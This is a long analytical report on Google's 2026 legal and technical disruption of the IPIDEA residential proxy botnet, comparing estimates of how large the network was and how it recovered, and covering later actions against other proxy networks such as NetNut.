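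Google had to show that it was itself a victim, so it told the court that it had refunded advertisers for fraudulent traffic, spent heavily investigating the botnet and suffered damage to its reputation. The judge found that Google was likely to win and issued the injunction on 27 June 2025.

The order required domain registries to move the listed domains to a registrar of Google's choice, within three business days if practicable. It also allowed Google to ask hosting companies to block traffic and switch off servers. Google posted a $75,000 bond, the usual protection for defendants in case an injunction turns out to be wrong.

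This method could work against a company in Xuzhou because it doesn't depend on the defendants obeying the court. The Hacker News lists 17 domains for IPIDEA's brands and SDKs, and 15 of them end in .com. Verisign, which runs the .com registry, is an American company and has to follow American court orders.

Google may have used the BadBox case against IPIDEA, but without the court filings this is a guess. The judge in that case had allowed Google to ask for changes to the order if it identified more domains or participants in the scheme. However, the order doesn't mention IPIDEA, and Google's statement that it took "them" to court fits a new lawsuit at least as well.

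The BadBox arguments would also apply less clearly to IPIDEA. The BadBox defendants put malware on people's devices without asking, which is a fairly clear case of unauthorised access. Some of IPIDEA's users had agreed to share their connections, and the company could blame app developers for failing to ask the others. Google would have had to persuade the judge that IPIDEA was responsible for what those developers did, perhaps by citing the VPN apps that IPIDEA's operators controlled or the company's payments to the developers.

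As far as anyone has reported, the legal action left the Tier Two servers largely untouched. For servers in the United States, a court order like the one in the BadBox case would have let Google ask the hosting companies to act. Sophos' *Google wins court order to force ISPs to filter botnet traffic* explains that Google had also won an order against the operators of CryptBot, another malware network, which covered any addresses they moved to and let Google amend its list. Even with such an order, Google would have had to keep up with IPIDEA's daily server changes.

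### What Cloudflare, Spur and Lumen did

Cloudflare, which runs name servers for many websites, worked with Google to disrupt lookups of IPIDEA's domains, SC Media reports. If Cloudflare stops answering for a domain, lookups fail once any saved copies of the old answer expire.

Cloudflare can quickly stop resolving domains that use its name servers, but a domain's owner can normally switch to another company's. A court order to the registry prevents this by taking control of the domain away from the owner, but it may take several days to carry out, so the two measures work well together. It is unclear whether Cloudflare acted under Google's court order or under its own rules for customers. Cloudflare could do nothing about domains that used another provider's name servers.

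The Institute for Security and Technology says that research by Spur and Lumen's Black Lotus Labs informed the operation, but the published accounts don't specify which company found what. The two companies see different parts of a proxy network. Spur tracks the home IP addresses that proxy services sell. Lumen carries a lot of internet traffic, so it can see devices contacting control servers even without access to the devices themselves. According to Lumen's *Symbiotic Parasites*, Black Lotus Labs has monitored more than 30 malicious proxy botnets over several years.

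Taking apart the SDKs had shown Google which servers an app was built to contact, but Google still needed to know how much of the network those SDKs accounted for. Lumen's traffic records would have helped because they show which servers millions of devices actually contact, including any that the analysts missed. Lumen also kept watching after the domains went down, so someone other than Google could measure the result.

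Lumen had blocked traffic on its own network to Kimwolf's control servers, but the reports of the January operation don't say it did the same to IPIDEA. Such a block would affect only traffic that crosses Lumen's network.

### Sharing the technical details

Google gave its findings on the SDKs and proxy software to platform providers, law enforcement and research firms. It doesn't control what runs on Windows computers, iPhones or LG's televisions, so it needed other companies to act there.

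Companies could use the shared list of control domains to block connections to them, but the list goes out of date when the operators register new ones. Security programs and app stores could use the shared description of the code to recognise the SDK itself, even inside an app with a new name. Uren argues that IPIDEA therefore can't easily recover just by moving to new domains and rebranding, because the operators would also have to rework their SDKs to avoid detection.

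How much the shared information helps depends on what the recipients do with it. A description of the code helps a Windows user only if the computer's antivirus program uses it. The reports from January don't mention any arrests, or any removals by Microsoft, Apple or LG. It is unclear which police forces received the information and whether Chinese authorities were among them. If IPIDEA's managers were in China, American police could do little to them directly.

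### What Play Protect could and couldn't do

Play Protect was the only one of Google's own measures that removed IPIDEA's code from devices. It checks the apps on an Android phone, including those from outside Google's store, which mattered because GTIG had found about 600 apps with IPIDEA's code across several download sources. After Google updated it, Play Protect warned users about apps containing the code, removed them automatically from certified devices and blocked attempts to reinstall them.

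Removing an app has a more lasting effect on a phone than taking down a domain, because a phone without the SDK can't rejoin the network when IPIDEA sets up new control servers. The user loses the whole app, though, because Play Protect can't remove only the SDK. The developer can release a new version without it.

Some people probably also lost apps they had chosen to install to earn money. Google's public statement doesn't mention these users. Removing the apps may still be reasonable, since a proxy customer's attack can affect other people in the house or website owners. But the argument that Google was protecting people from hidden software doesn't apply to users who knew what they had installed.

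Play Protect could not protect cheap television boxes. It is part of Google's apps and services, which manufacturers can include only on devices that pass Google's certification tests. Many off-brand manufacturers skip certification. In *We're taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet*, Google (2025) acknowledged that the open-source version of Android lacks Google's security protections.

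SC Media reports that some uncertified boxes came with IPIDEA's SDKs preinstalled, and Google could not remove them. A factory reset may not help either, because it normally restores the manufacturer's software. The surest remedy is to unplug the box. Google publishes a list of Android TV partners so people can check a brand before buying.

Play Protect doesn't run on Windows computers, iPhones or LG televisions either. The only direct effect of Google's action on all these devices was the loss of the control domains, unless another company used the shared details to remove the code.

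### Why Google attacked the network instead of its users

More than 550 hacking groups were using IPIDEA, partly to avoid being identified, and some worked from countries that are unlikely to hand them over. That would have made it hard to pursue them one at a time. But they all depended on IPIDEA's servers while using its network, so one operation against the servers could inconvenience hundreds of groups without identifying any of them.

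Snyder told CyberScoop that going after criminals' tools can "impose significant costs on the ecosystem" that they can't easily or quickly recover. IPIDEA had spent years signing up developers, getting its code onto millions of devices and promoting its brands. A proxy company that loses millions of devices has to recruit them again or get them from someone else, whereas an attacker can replace a lost login in minutes.

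The weakness in this reasoning is that IPIDEA's customers could go elsewhere, as the mix of services behind the 2024 password-guessing attacks suggests. Its operators could also buy capacity from competitors, which Google acknowledged in July 2026 is how proxy companies respond to losing devices. Google also acknowledged that it would have to target several connected providers to have a lasting effect.

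Snyder didn't present the January action as final. He described dozens, perhaps hundreds, of brands and shell companies, and said they had "survived takedowns before". Google also called for stronger regulation of proxy providers and asked app developers to check the SDKs they use. The case for attacking shared tools is still fairly strong, because raising attackers' costs is worthwhile even if most of them carry on, but it would be much weaker if IPIDEA turned out to be cheap to replace.

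### IPIDEA's complaint that nobody contacted it

iTnews asked GTIG to comment on IPIDEA's statement, which complained that Google had published its allegations without contacting the company first. The article contains no reply.

Google wrote in its announcement, which The Hacker News quotes, that proxy providers "may claim ignorance or close these security gaps when notified". Google also found providers' claims hard to verify, so it evidently doubted that a warning would lead to changes it could check.

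Secrecy also helps a domain seizure work, because a company that knows it is about to lose its control domains can send its devices new addresses first. In the BadBox case, the judge told hosting companies and other service providers not to warn the defendants before carrying out the order. Google had also requested the first restraining order in that case under seal, without the defendants present.

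Google had good reason not to contact IPIDEA before seizing the control domains, although IPIDEA's complaint has some merit. IPIDEA was a company with a known name and home city, and it had fixed the Kimwolf weakness within eleven days of Synthient's private warning, which suggests that it would at least have answered a letter. But Synthient was asking it to repair a fault, which it could do with little loss. Google objected to how IPIDEA got its devices, and fixing that properly might have meant giving up a large part of the network. A warning would also have given the operators time to protect the network.

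A court can act before hearing from the defendant, who can still contest the case afterwards. It isn't publicly known whether IPIDEA has tried to contest the January action, but defendants in an earlier Google case did. In December 2021 Google won an emergency order against two Russians whom it accused of running Glupteba, a botnet of more than a million Windows computers. They ignored the case at first, and the court clerk recorded a default against them. The judge cancelled the default after they argued that Google hadn't properly served them and that the court had no jurisdiction, SDNY Blog reports. Google eventually won a default judgment.

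### A private company and the courts

*Google files groundbreaking civil suit to disrupt massive botnet with blockchain backup* (2021), by the law firm DLA Piper, described Google's lawsuit over Glupteba as part of a trend towards private companies acting against cybercrime without help from law enforcement. Unlike a prosecutor, who is supposed to act for the public, Google has customers and competitors. Its lawsuit against SerpApi suggests that it stood to gain from the loss of a large network that scrapers could use to avoid its defences. A judge still had to approve the seizures, but a judge who hears from only one side depends heavily on that side's evidence.

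Lawyers have also questioned orders that bind companies outside the lawsuit. In an older case about fake Chanel goods, a judge ordered registries, search engines and social networks to act against hundreds of websites, though none of these companies was a defendant. The lawyer Venkat Balasubramani called this "extraordinarily broad" and doubted that the court could direct a registry this way, according to eWeek's *Facebook, Google Get U.S. Court Order to Remove Fake Chanel Websites*. The BadBox judge relied on the All Writs Act, which lets federal courts issue orders they need to make their decisions effective. The Act gives such orders a firmer legal basis but doesn't make them narrower.

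There has been little independent legal comment on the IPIDEA action itself. Uren strongly supports it and wants governments to encourage more such actions. He quotes Sezaneh Seymour, who wrote a report on civil takedowns for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington. Seymour thinks that lawsuits like Google's work well and that proposals to let companies hack back against criminals are "a distraction". In a lawsuit, a judge at least decides whether the company can act against its target.

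Seymour's main criticism is that the process is too slow. It can take months, and even Google has completed only a handful of takedowns. Seymour wants Congress to create a specialised court for these cases, and suggests that in the meantime the government could simplify procedures and provide templates for evidence.

Faster court orders would help against operators who can replace a domain in a day, but judges would have less time to examine evidence presented by only one side. Publishing the filings after a seizure would let other people check that evidence. In the BadBox case, Google announced its lawsuit about seven weeks after the first restraining order, and the injunction is now public. More than ten months have passed since the action against IPIDEA, so the seizure no longer needs secrecy, and Google could answer many of the remaining questions by releasing the complaint and the order.

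## How much capacity was lost and how it returned

Before Google acted, Lumen saw about 8.5 million home connections contacting IPIDEA's control servers each day. A day after Google's announcement, it saw about five million, a drop of roughly 40%. By early July 2026, the network was larger than it had been in January. Other published figures for IPIDEA's size range from under three million to more than 100 million, mostly because they count different things over different lengths of time.

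### Why the size estimates differ

Most researchers count IP addresses because they can't see the devices behind them. If an internet provider gives a household a new address every day, one enrolled television box there will use about thirty addresses in a month, and anyone counting addresses will record about thirty proxies instead of one.

Counting addresses can also understate the number of devices. If the household has an enrolled phone, laptop and television box, all three share the router's address and look like a single proxy. *The Residential Proxy Problem*, an analysis by Martins and Donnini for IPinfo, points out that mobile carriers often put many customers behind one address, so what looks like one phone may be hundreds of devices. For these reasons, *Inside Residential IP Proxies*, by Chiapponi, Dacier and Thonnard, warns that the number of addresses in a proxy network does not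 match the number of devices.

Over a long period, changing addresses usually distort a count of devices more than shared addresses do. In *The Symbiosis of Residential Proxy Services and Malware Ecosystems*, a study for the security company Bitsight, Santos recorded the exit addresses of 30 proxy services from 19 January to 15 March 2026. He saw 8.4 million different addresses in the busiest 24 hours, 13.7 million in the busiest 72 hours, 36.8 million in the last 30 days and 53.3 million over all 55 days. Some of the increase came from devices joining or coming back online, but much of it was probably the same devices under new addresses.

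Martins and Donnini measured how quickly addresses change by following 86 million of the older type, IPv4, over 90 days. The average address was visible for just under eight days, and a third appeared only once. If "visible" means that an address was on sale for about eight of the 90 days, a network with one million addresses on sale every day would offer more than 11 million different addresses in three months. Addresses of the newer type, IPv6, change even faster, and 87% appeared only once.

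So a figure for the size of a proxy network means little without the period it covers.

### How large the network was before the disruption

IPIDEA's own figures ranged from 6.1 million addresses updated daily to a pool of more than 100 million. Even the smallest figure is hard to interpret because the company also advertised 69,000 new addresses a day, according to The Hacker News. If the other addresses had stayed the same, customers would have seen about eight million different addresses in a month.

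Antoine Vastel, a cybersecurity researcher who runs a proxy detection database, found twice that number. On 29 January 2026 he published a list of 16,192,293 addresses that IPIDEA's brands had used in the previous 30 days. According to Proxyway's *We Tested Smartproxy.org’s IP Pool*, which later used the list, Vastel had sent traffic through every address to confirm that it worked. About 13.4 million of the addresses came from PyProxy, 2.2 million from PIA S5 Proxy and 0.5 million from Luna Proxy. Vastel left out any address he had last seen at a provider outside the IPIDEA group, so the list probably missed some that IPIDEA was also selling.

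IPinfo has counted 44.7 million IPv4 addresses across IPIDEA's brands since the third quarter of 2025. Its total is larger than Vastel's because it covers a longer period, so it doesn't mean that the network had nearly three times as many devices.

Lumen could count devices without buying access, because it could see them contact IPIDEA's control servers. Before the disruption, it saw an average of about 8.5 million devices a day. Lumen's Chris Formosa told CyberScoop that the true population was probably 10 to 11 million, because the company could see only part of it. Lumen's estimate is the most useful one for judging the disruption, since it covers a single day and includes every brand that used the shared servers. However, the adjustment to 10 to 11 million is a judgement by Lumen's staff that outsiders can't check.

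Santos got a much lower daily figure, a peak of 2.8 million exit nodes across five of the brands. Luna Proxy peaked at 1.85 million and 922 Proxy at 1.64 million. These two peaks add up to more than the peak for all five brands, so either they fell on different days or the two brands were selling many of the same connections. The second explanation is likely because GTIG found that the brands shared one system.

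| Source | What the figure counts | Period | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPIDEA's advertising, in The Hacker News | Addresses "updated daily" | One day | 6.1 million |
| Lumen, in CyberScoop | Proxies contacting the control servers | Daily average before the disruption | 8.5 million |
| Santos | Exit nodes of five brands | Busiest day, January to March 2026 | 2.8 million |
| Vastel, in Proxyway | Working addresses of three brands | 30 days to 29 January 2026 | 16.2 million |
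| IPinfo | IPv4 addresses across the brands | Since the third quarter of 2025 | 44.7 million |

The measured figures conflict less than they seem to. Using IPinfo's eight-day average, Lumen's 8.5 million a day implies at least 32 million addresses in a month, twice as many as Vastel found. But Vastel and Santos could record an address only when IPIDEA routed one of their requests through it, while Lumen could also see idle connected devices. All of these measurements fit reasonably well with a network of several million devices on a typical day, perhaps as many as ten million.

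Counts by brand can also mislead. In October 2025, Krebs on Security published a list of large proxy services from the security firm Spur, with 9.3 million proxies for ABC Proxy and 3.2 million for IPIDEA. According to GTIG, both brands belonged to the same network. The IPIDEA figure alone therefore makes the network look much smaller than it was, but adding the two figures could count the same connections twice.

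None of the measurements supports a pool of 100 million, unless IPIDEA was counting every address it had ever used. Exaggeration is common in the trade. In 2022 Chiapponi and colleagues tested four other large providers, and their results did not confirm the sizes the providers claimed. For example, they made about 22.4 million connections through Oxylabs in 110 days and saw 6.7 million different addresses. If a provider picked at random from a fixed pool of 50 million, that many connections should reach about 18 million different addresses. But a provider may favour its most reliable devices, so this kind of test can't rule out a large reserve that customers rarely see.

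Police figures can be just as hard to compare. Dutch police said another proxy service, ASOCKS, had 17 million addresses, while Lumen had measured an average of 100,000 to 200,000 victims. A long counting period could explain part of this difference, but probably not all.

### The first cut

Formosa gave his first results on Thursday 29 January, the day after Google's announcement. They showed that the number of devices a day had fallen by about 3.5 million, or 41%, from 8.5 million to about five million. If the part of the network that Lumen couldn't see shrank by the same proportion, the total loss was between four and four and a half million.

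Google's statement that it had reduced the pool "by millions" fits this result, but it would also fit almost any large loss. The *Wall Street Journal*'s figure of more than nine million Android devices is harder to reconcile with Lumen's data because it exceeds Lumen's entire daily count. It would be most of the network even if the true population was 11 million.

Some of the difference comes from the wording. According to Dubois, the newspaper reported that Google's measures were expected to knock nine million devices off the network, so the figure was a forecast. It may have included every Android device with IPIDEA's code, even phones that seldom connected. A phone that relays traffic one day a week adds one to a total of devices but only about a seventh to a daily average. Play Protect may also have needed more than a day to reach all the phones.

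Lumen's later figures don't show IPIDEA's network shrinking to a small fraction of its old size. If Google did remove nine million devices, either many of them were rarely online or IPIDEA replaced them quickly.

### Why other trackers saw a collapse

Researchers who were buying access like ordinary customers saw a far larger drop. IPinfo told iTNews that its counts of active addresses for 922 Proxy and PyProxy fell by 99.9% and 99.87% almost immediately after the announcement. On 4 February the DNS records that pointed customers to the two services disappeared. But the servers were still running, and the researchers resumed collecting data by connecting directly to their IP addresses.

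By 1 February, Santos's count for IPIDEA's brands had fallen to zero, and it stayed there for 24 days. This was because Bitsight's accounts had run out of bandwidth, not because the devices had vanished. The brands' websites were offline, so nobody could log in to buy more bandwidth.

Given that explanation, Bitsight's data shows how badly the loss of the websites hurt retail sales, not that Google had destroyed the network. An ordinary customer with an empty account was in the same position as Bitsight and may well have gone to a competitor. Ipregistry's *Inside the NetNut Takedown* (2026) reports, citing Ben Brundage of Synthient, that NetNut took on much of the demand that IPIDEA lost.

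About a week after the takedown, resellers were advertising access to IPIDEA's services on several underground forums, according to Santos. He took this as a sign that the market was desperate for the network to return. If the resellers could deliver what they advertised, the advertisements also suggest that some sales channels were still working.

### The recovery from February to July

Bitsight could see the network again on about 25 February and counted 2.24 million exit nodes that day, 20% below the earlier peak of 2.8 million. Santos describes this as an instant return to the level before the disruption. He argues that rebuilding a destroyed network would have been slow, so the operators must have kept control of most of the devices. The argument is fairly strong, but Bitsight couldn't see the network for 24 days, and some rebuilding may have happened then.

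Lumen's account of the same months is less dramatic but broadly consistent. Lumen reports that IPIDEA was operating again "within hours", but that its traffic was about 33% lower and its number of victims 25% lower for months. Traffic may have fallen more than the number of devices because the network had also lost customers.

Lumen's figures for the size of the first drop don't quite agree. A fall from 8.5 million devices to five million is a cut of 41%, but a lasting loss of 25% would leave about 6.4 million. In July Lumen wrote that IPIDEA had close to ten million daily addresses, roughly six million more than immediately after the disruption. That puts the low point at about four million, less than half the earlier average. Perhaps the network fell to four or five million at first, regained one or two million soon afterwards and then stayed at that level until the spring. Lumen has not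 published the daily counts that would confirm this.

#### Where the devices went in February

Santos believes that IPIDEA's operators kept earning money from the devices by sending their connections to other proxy companies. His evidence comes mainly from Vo1d, a malware family that Bitsight tracks through sinkholes. On 25 January, the day before the takedown by his account, Bitsight saw 302,238 Vo1d infections among the exit nodes of IPIDEA's brands, 55% of all the Vo1d infections it could see. On 15 February, when it could no longer see IPIDEA's brands, it found at least 429,687 Vo1d infections among 5.2 million exit nodes at other services.

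The February count proves that infected devices were still available to proxy customers, but not that IPIDEA's operators had moved them. Several companies could have been selling access to many of the same devices before the disruption. Measuring a shift would require the number of Vo1d infections at those other services in January, which Santos doesn't give.

Santos also argues that IPIDEA got a steady supply of devices through partnerships with the groups behind the malware families Vo1d, BadBox and RootSTV. Between 15% and 26% of the exit nodes in the IPIDEA group showed signs of these infections. Across all the proxy services and malware that Bitsight tracked, the range was 14% to 21%, so IPIDEA doesn't stand out very much. Santos estimates that the true share for IPIDEA was close to 50%, since sinkholes detect only devices that try to contact them. Infections alone can't show whether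 the malware groups had an agreement with IPIDEA or had simply installed its software to collect the payments.

#### Losses at other networks

Some of IPIDEA's competitors shrank too, though Kookeey lost nothing. Lumen reports that Popa, the botnet behind NetNut, lost around 15% of its devices when Google acted against IPIDEA and never fully recovered. Jaguar, a Chinese-run proxy network with about 600,000 addresses a day, suffered significant losses from February to May. Lumen thinks the disruption probably interfered with how Jaguar's malware spread.

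These losses are evidence that not every connection IPIDEA lost moved to a competitor. If Play Protect removed an app that contained both IPIDEA's SDK and a competitor's, the phone left both networks. Lumen doesn't say whether this happened to Popa, but it would explain a sudden drop.

Jaguar started growing again around the time IPIDEA moved its devices to new control servers. IPIDEA began testing and deploying them in late March and had moved most of its devices by mid-May. When Lumen wrote its report in July, only 15% of devices still used the old servers. IPIDEA had also launched new brands by then.

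### The same addresses under other names

IPinfo told iTNews that the address pools of IPIDEA's affiliated brands overlapped by 74% to 88% with those of at least 11 other proxy services. The overlap was highest with 2captcha (87.9%), sparkproxies (87.69%) and mangoproxy (85.31%). IPinfo later reported in a white paper that 92.7% of IPIDEA's addresses also appeared at other providers.

IPinfo collects this data by using the proxy services itself, which is good evidence that each service could use the address. Ben Dowling, IPinfo's co-chief executive, concluded that a takedown aimed at one brand doesn't remove its addresses from the market, because other providers still make money from the same devices.

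IPIDEA's 92.7% overlap was higher than usual, but sharing addresses is normal in this business. Martins and Donnini found that 70% of IPv4 addresses were available from several providers. This is the best comparison for IPIDEA, whose total of 44.7 million contains only IPv4 addresses. IPinfo often cites a figure of 46% for all residential proxy addresses, but that includes IPv6 addresses, which seldom appear in more than one pool, so it makes the gap look much larger.

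The long counting periods also make the overlap look larger. An internet provider could assign an address to an IPIDEA exit node in October, then reassign it to a different household with another company's proxy in December. The address would count as shared even though no device was in both networks.

#### Proxyway's test of Smartproxy.org

In February 2026, Proxyway tested only one seller, Smartproxy.org. It already suspected that the company had ties to IPIDEA, partly because the company sold cheap unlimited plans like those of IPIDEA's brands and disclosed little about where its addresses came from.

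Proxyway bought an ordinary one-week Smartproxy.org plan and sent about seven million requests through it to a page that recorded the exit address. About 6.3 million requests succeeded, from 2,023,029 different addresses. Of these addresses, 773,087 (38.2%) were also on Vastel's list of 16.2 million IPIDEA addresses.

The matches made up 4.8% of Vastel's list. That list was eight times as long as the list of Smartproxy.org addresses, so the share could not have exceeded 12.5% even if every Smartproxy.org address had matched. The low share is therefore not evidence against a link.

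Proxyway concluded that Smartproxy.org very likely resold IPIDEA's network or got a large share of its addresses from IPIDEA. It argued that two independent pools would hardly match this often by chance, since there are more than four billion IPv4 addresses. It also cited an IPinfo estimate that only about 40% of the IPv4 addresses in a residential proxy pool are still there a month later. With that much turnover, even a seller that got all its addresses from IPIDEA would fall well short of a 100% match.

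The weak point in this argument is the comparison with four billion addresses. Proxy companies draw only from the much smaller set of homes with proxy software on a device, and most of those IPv4 addresses are available from several sellers.

Proxyway's 38% match between Smartproxy.org's pool and Vastel's list could occur even if Smartproxy.org had no special relationship with IPIDEA and bought a random mixture of everything on the market. The expected match would be about 19% if the market had 86 million addresses, as in IPinfo's 90-day count, and 44% if it had 36.8 million, as in Santos's 30-day count. Both estimates are crude because the studies cover different providers and dates.

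Proxyway's result therefore can't distinguish a reseller of IPIDEA from a company that buys from many suppliers. The distinction may not matter much to a customer, because a company that buys from many suppliers would probably get some of IPIDEA's connections anyway, directly or through a reseller. Proxyway could have made a stronger case by running the same test on a seller with no suspected link to IPIDEA, or by testing Smartproxy.org before the disruption as well as after.

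The matches also don't show who was supplying whom, as Proxyway acknowledges. Smartproxy.org could have been buying from IPIDEA, IPIDEA could have been buying from Smartproxy.org, or both could have had the same supplier.

The test also provides little evidence about regrowth. Proxyway found that many connections IPIDEA had sold in January were still on sale under another name in February, which is evidence that they survived. Proxyway would have had to count IPIDEA's network more than once to find out whether it was growing.

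#### Who benefits from these findings

IPinfo, Proxyway and Decodo all have a commercial interest in this research. IPinfo sells a service that detects residential proxies, and customers have more reason to buy it if takedowns leave the addresses in circulation. IPinfo's *Why 79 Million Proxy IPs Don't Disappear After a Takedown* moves directly from the overlap figures to the kind of detection the company offers. Its title is also misleading. The 79 million is a count of addresses at six providers over 90 days, and Martins and Donnini found that 59% of IPv4 addresses did not reappear more than 30 days after they were first seen. Most addresses do disappear from the proxy trade, though the devices behind them may remain in it.

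Proxyway earns money from affiliate links, which normally pay a website when its readers buy something. This gives it a reason to favour the proxy companies that pay it. However, it described its method in detail and used a public list, so anyone who paid for a week's access could have repeated the test.

Decodo, a Lithuanian proxy company called Smartproxy until 2025, has the most obvious interest because it says Smartproxy.org is impersonating it. In May, *Smartproxy.org Impersonates Our Brand And Routes Users Into IPs Tied To IPIDEA* (Kazlauskas, 2026) presented Proxyway's results on Decodo's website as a warning to customers. The article adds no measurements, so it shouldn't count as a second confirmation. It also quotes Decodo's chief executive describing infrastructure that "over 500 threat groups were using last week", although Google had made that count in January.

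Lumen and Bitsight sell security services too, so they benefit when threats like IPIDEA recover. But Lumen had also helped Google with the disruption, which gave it some reason to present the operation as a success. That makes its report that IPIDEA had grown beyond its old size more credible.

### Buying capacity from competitors

In July 2026 Google said it had seen after the IPIDEA disruption that individual proxy networks "can appear resilient". It said operators whose own botnets had shrunk began buying capacity from competitors, in effect becoming resellers.

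A proxy company can therefore restore the size of the pool it sells before it rebuilds its own network. If a company with five million devices loses two million and rents access to two million of a competitor's, its customers will see a pool of the original size. So will a researcher who buys access, and who may then report a full recovery. The company still has only three million devices of its own and now has to pay for the rest.

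Lumen found that the disruption did not affect IPIDEA's existing links with NetNut, Kookeey and other large proxy services, and that these links probably helped IPIDEA recover quickly. NetNut, one of IPIDEA's suppliers, benefited most from the takedown if Brundage is right that it gained many of IPIDEA's customers.

Capacity bought from other services may be worse than what it replaces. Lumen gives the example of NSOCKS, a smaller proxy service that it disrupted in 2024. While NSOCKS was trying to rebuild, it resold connections from other services, including NetNut and IPIDEA, and warned customers that the new addresses might be of "worse quality". Buying capacity is also less profitable because operators have to pay suppliers, so Lumen expects them to go back to their own devices once they have enrolled enough of them.

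Google's action probably cost IPIDEA a lot of money even in the months when it could still offer a large proxy pool. The amount is unknown because neither IPIDEA nor its suppliers have published their sales or prices for that period.

### The latest measurement

Lumen's July report contains the most recent public measurement of IPIDEA's own size. The report is undated, but it mentions the action against NetNut at the start of July, and *ТВ-приставка крутит фильмы в 4K и параллельно отмывает грязный трафик для IPIDEA* (Antipov, 2026) covered it on a Russian security news site on 28 July. According to Lumen, IPIDEA passed its pre-disruption size in early July, a little over five months after Google's announcement, and had reached close to ten million addresses a day. This is about 18% above the earlier average of 8.5 million.

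It is less clear how many of the ten million were IPIDEA's own. Lumen calls them victims and compares them with the "original botnet size", which suggests it was counting devices under IPIDEA's control, as it had in January. A device that IPIDEA rented would normally keep contacting its supplier's servers, so it would not appear in that count. But Lumen also attributes part of the recovery to "new IP pools" that IPIDEA reached through other providers. If Lumen's total includes some of those addresses, IPIDEA's own network may still have been smaller than in January.

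The figure may also be out of date. It comes from about the time Google and the FBI acted against NetNut, one of IPIDEA's sources of extra connections, and Lumen has not published a newer one.

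## Later operations against other proxy networks

In the ten months after Google's action against IPIDEA, police and technology companies used different legal powers to act against several other networks that hijacked or sold home internet connections. Dutch police targeted control servers, the FBI and Google targeted a proxy company with shareholders, and Google later cut off a manufacturer that it says had built malware into its own television boxes.

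| Operation | Main target | Power used | Early result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPIDEA, January 2026 | Control domains, storefronts and apps | Google's civil court action; Play Protect | Daily devices fell by about 40%, then passed the old level by July |
| Dutch botnet, May 2026 | 200 control servers | Police seizure; shutdown by the hosting company | Control servers offline |
| NetNut, July 2026 | Domains, Google accounts and apps | FBI seizure; Google's terms of service; Play Protect | Traffic fell sharply, and the owner suspended service |
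| XCPE, November 2026 | A manufacturer's servers and its affiliates' domains | Google's legal action; a ban from certified Android | Google expects more than 11 million devices to lose contact with their operators |

### The Dutch botnet of May 2026

On 28 May 2026 the Dutch authorities announced that they had disrupted a botnet of at least 17 million infected devices. A security researcher had reported the botnet to the Netherlands' National Cyber Security Centre, which told the police (NCSC, 2026). Investigators found 200 servers behind it, all in the Netherlands. The police seized several as evidence, and the hosting company took the botnet offline because criminals were using it.

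Google's action in January had left IPIDEA's thousands of Tier Two servers largely untouched. Two hundred servers in one country, apparently with one hosting company, are much easier to target because one police force can deal with all of them.

NCSC's statement doesn't mention any effort to clean the infected devices or to take over domains. If the devices have another way to find a control server, the operators could rent new servers abroad and start again.

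NCSC doesn't name the network. NL Times' *NCSC and Dutch police disrupt global botnet controlled via Netherlands-based servers* (2026) identifies it as Asocks, a residential proxy service. In *Botnet of more than 17 million devices dismantled*, Ars Technica could not independently confirm this but found it believable, partly because NCSC had published a warning about residential proxies the day before and linked the two posts. SecurityWeek wrote only that the botnet "allegedly" powered a proxy network.

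Asocks had been linked to a botnet before. In 2024 HUMAN Security found 28 apps in Google's store that had enrolled as many as 190,000 devices without their owners' approval. Asocks listed the infected devices' addresses among its proxies, which is fairly direct evidence of a link. The company did not answer Ars Technica's questions.

So the botnet was probably connected to Asocks, although 17 million is far more than Lumen's count of Asocks victims. Asocks may have been using only part of a larger botnet.

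No link between this botnet and IPIDEA is documented, and NCSC, NL Times and Ars Technica don't mention one. Some devices may well have been in both networks, but such overlap is common among large proxy services.

### NetNut and its evidence trail

NetNut was both a competitor and a supplier of IPIDEA. It belonged to Alarum Technologies, an Israeli company listed on Nasdaq and in Tel Aviv. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that on 2 July 2026 the FBI and criminal investigators from the IRS, the US tax authority, seized hundreds of domains associated with NetNut. Google acted on the same day.

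Many of the domains controlled Popa, the software that connected home devices to NetNut's network. Popa had spread mainly on unofficial Android television boxes. Researchers had been trying to find out who ran it, and Krebs on Security (2026) reported their findings two weeks before the seizure.

Some of the evidence came from domain names. When Google and its partners disrupted BadBox 2.0 in July 2025, Popa lost most of its control domains, and someone quickly registered several dozen replacements. Popa also began using an older domain then, ninjatech.io. Moishi Kramer, NetNut's vice president of research and development, had founded a company called Ninjatech.

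Kramer replied that Ninjatech had sold the Popa SDK about five years earlier and then closed. He said that buyers could have changed the code since then and that he no longer controlled the domain. This could explain Popa's connection to his old company.

It doesn't explain why Synthient, when it examined the software, saw traffic from NetNut's customers passing through devices with Popa. NetNut was therefore still using these devices in 2026, though in principle it could have been renting them from whoever had bought the SDK, as proxy companies often do. But Qurium, a non-profit that hosts websites for journalists, deliberately infected many Android devices, recorded how they joined the network, and concluded that NetNut itself operated Popa.

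Alarum said that the reports contained "demonstrably inaccurate assertions". It objected to the word "botnet", saying that the SDKs shared bandwidth but didn't give anyone control of the device, and it said NetNut placed significant emphasis on notice and consent. Synthient found that none of more than 20 publishers asked users for permission, which is hard to reconcile with Alarum's claim about consent.

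The investigation began before the June reports. In *FBI Probes Whether Alarum Unit Is Behind Co-Opted Home Devices*, Bleiberg (2026) wrote for Bloomberg that FBI agents had been examining the links between NetNut and Popa for more than a year.

### What the FBI and Google could each do

In the January action, a private company had to persuade a civil court. The FBI can use criminal law, as an earlier case shows. The U.S. Justice Department's *Application for a Warrant to Seize Property Subject to Forfeiture* (2024) concerns 911 S5, the proxy service that shut down in 2022. The government treated the service's domains as property it could confiscate and prepared a seizure notice to display to anyone who visited them.

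In March 2026 it again used warrants to seize a few dozen US-registered domains belonging to SocksEscort. This service had infected thousands of home and small-business routers, according to the IRS's *Authorities dismantle global malicious proxy service that deployed malware* (2026). The reports on NetNut don't describe the warrants, but that seizure probably worked similarly.

In its civil case over BadBox 2.0, Google had to show that it had lost money. The government doesn't have to show this in a criminal case, and it can follow a seizure with searches and charges. Krebs on Security's report on the NetNut seizure doesn't mention any arrests.

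Google's main new measure against NetNut was to disable the Google accounts and services that the operators had been using to send instructions to enrolled devices. It did this for violations of its terms of service and didn't need a court order. Traffic to Google is so common that few networks would block it, which makes its services a good place to hide such instructions, but Google can disable the operators' access. Google also updated Play Protect and shared technical details of the SDKs, as it had in January.

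On the first day of the seizure, the FBI took netnut.com, but readers of Krebs on Security noticed that netnut.io, which NetNut also used, was still advertising proxies. Krebs replied that the FBI was working on it. A registration record he posted shows that netnut.io had moved to the FBI's name servers by 3 July. By 8 July the FBI had also seized Alarum's own website.

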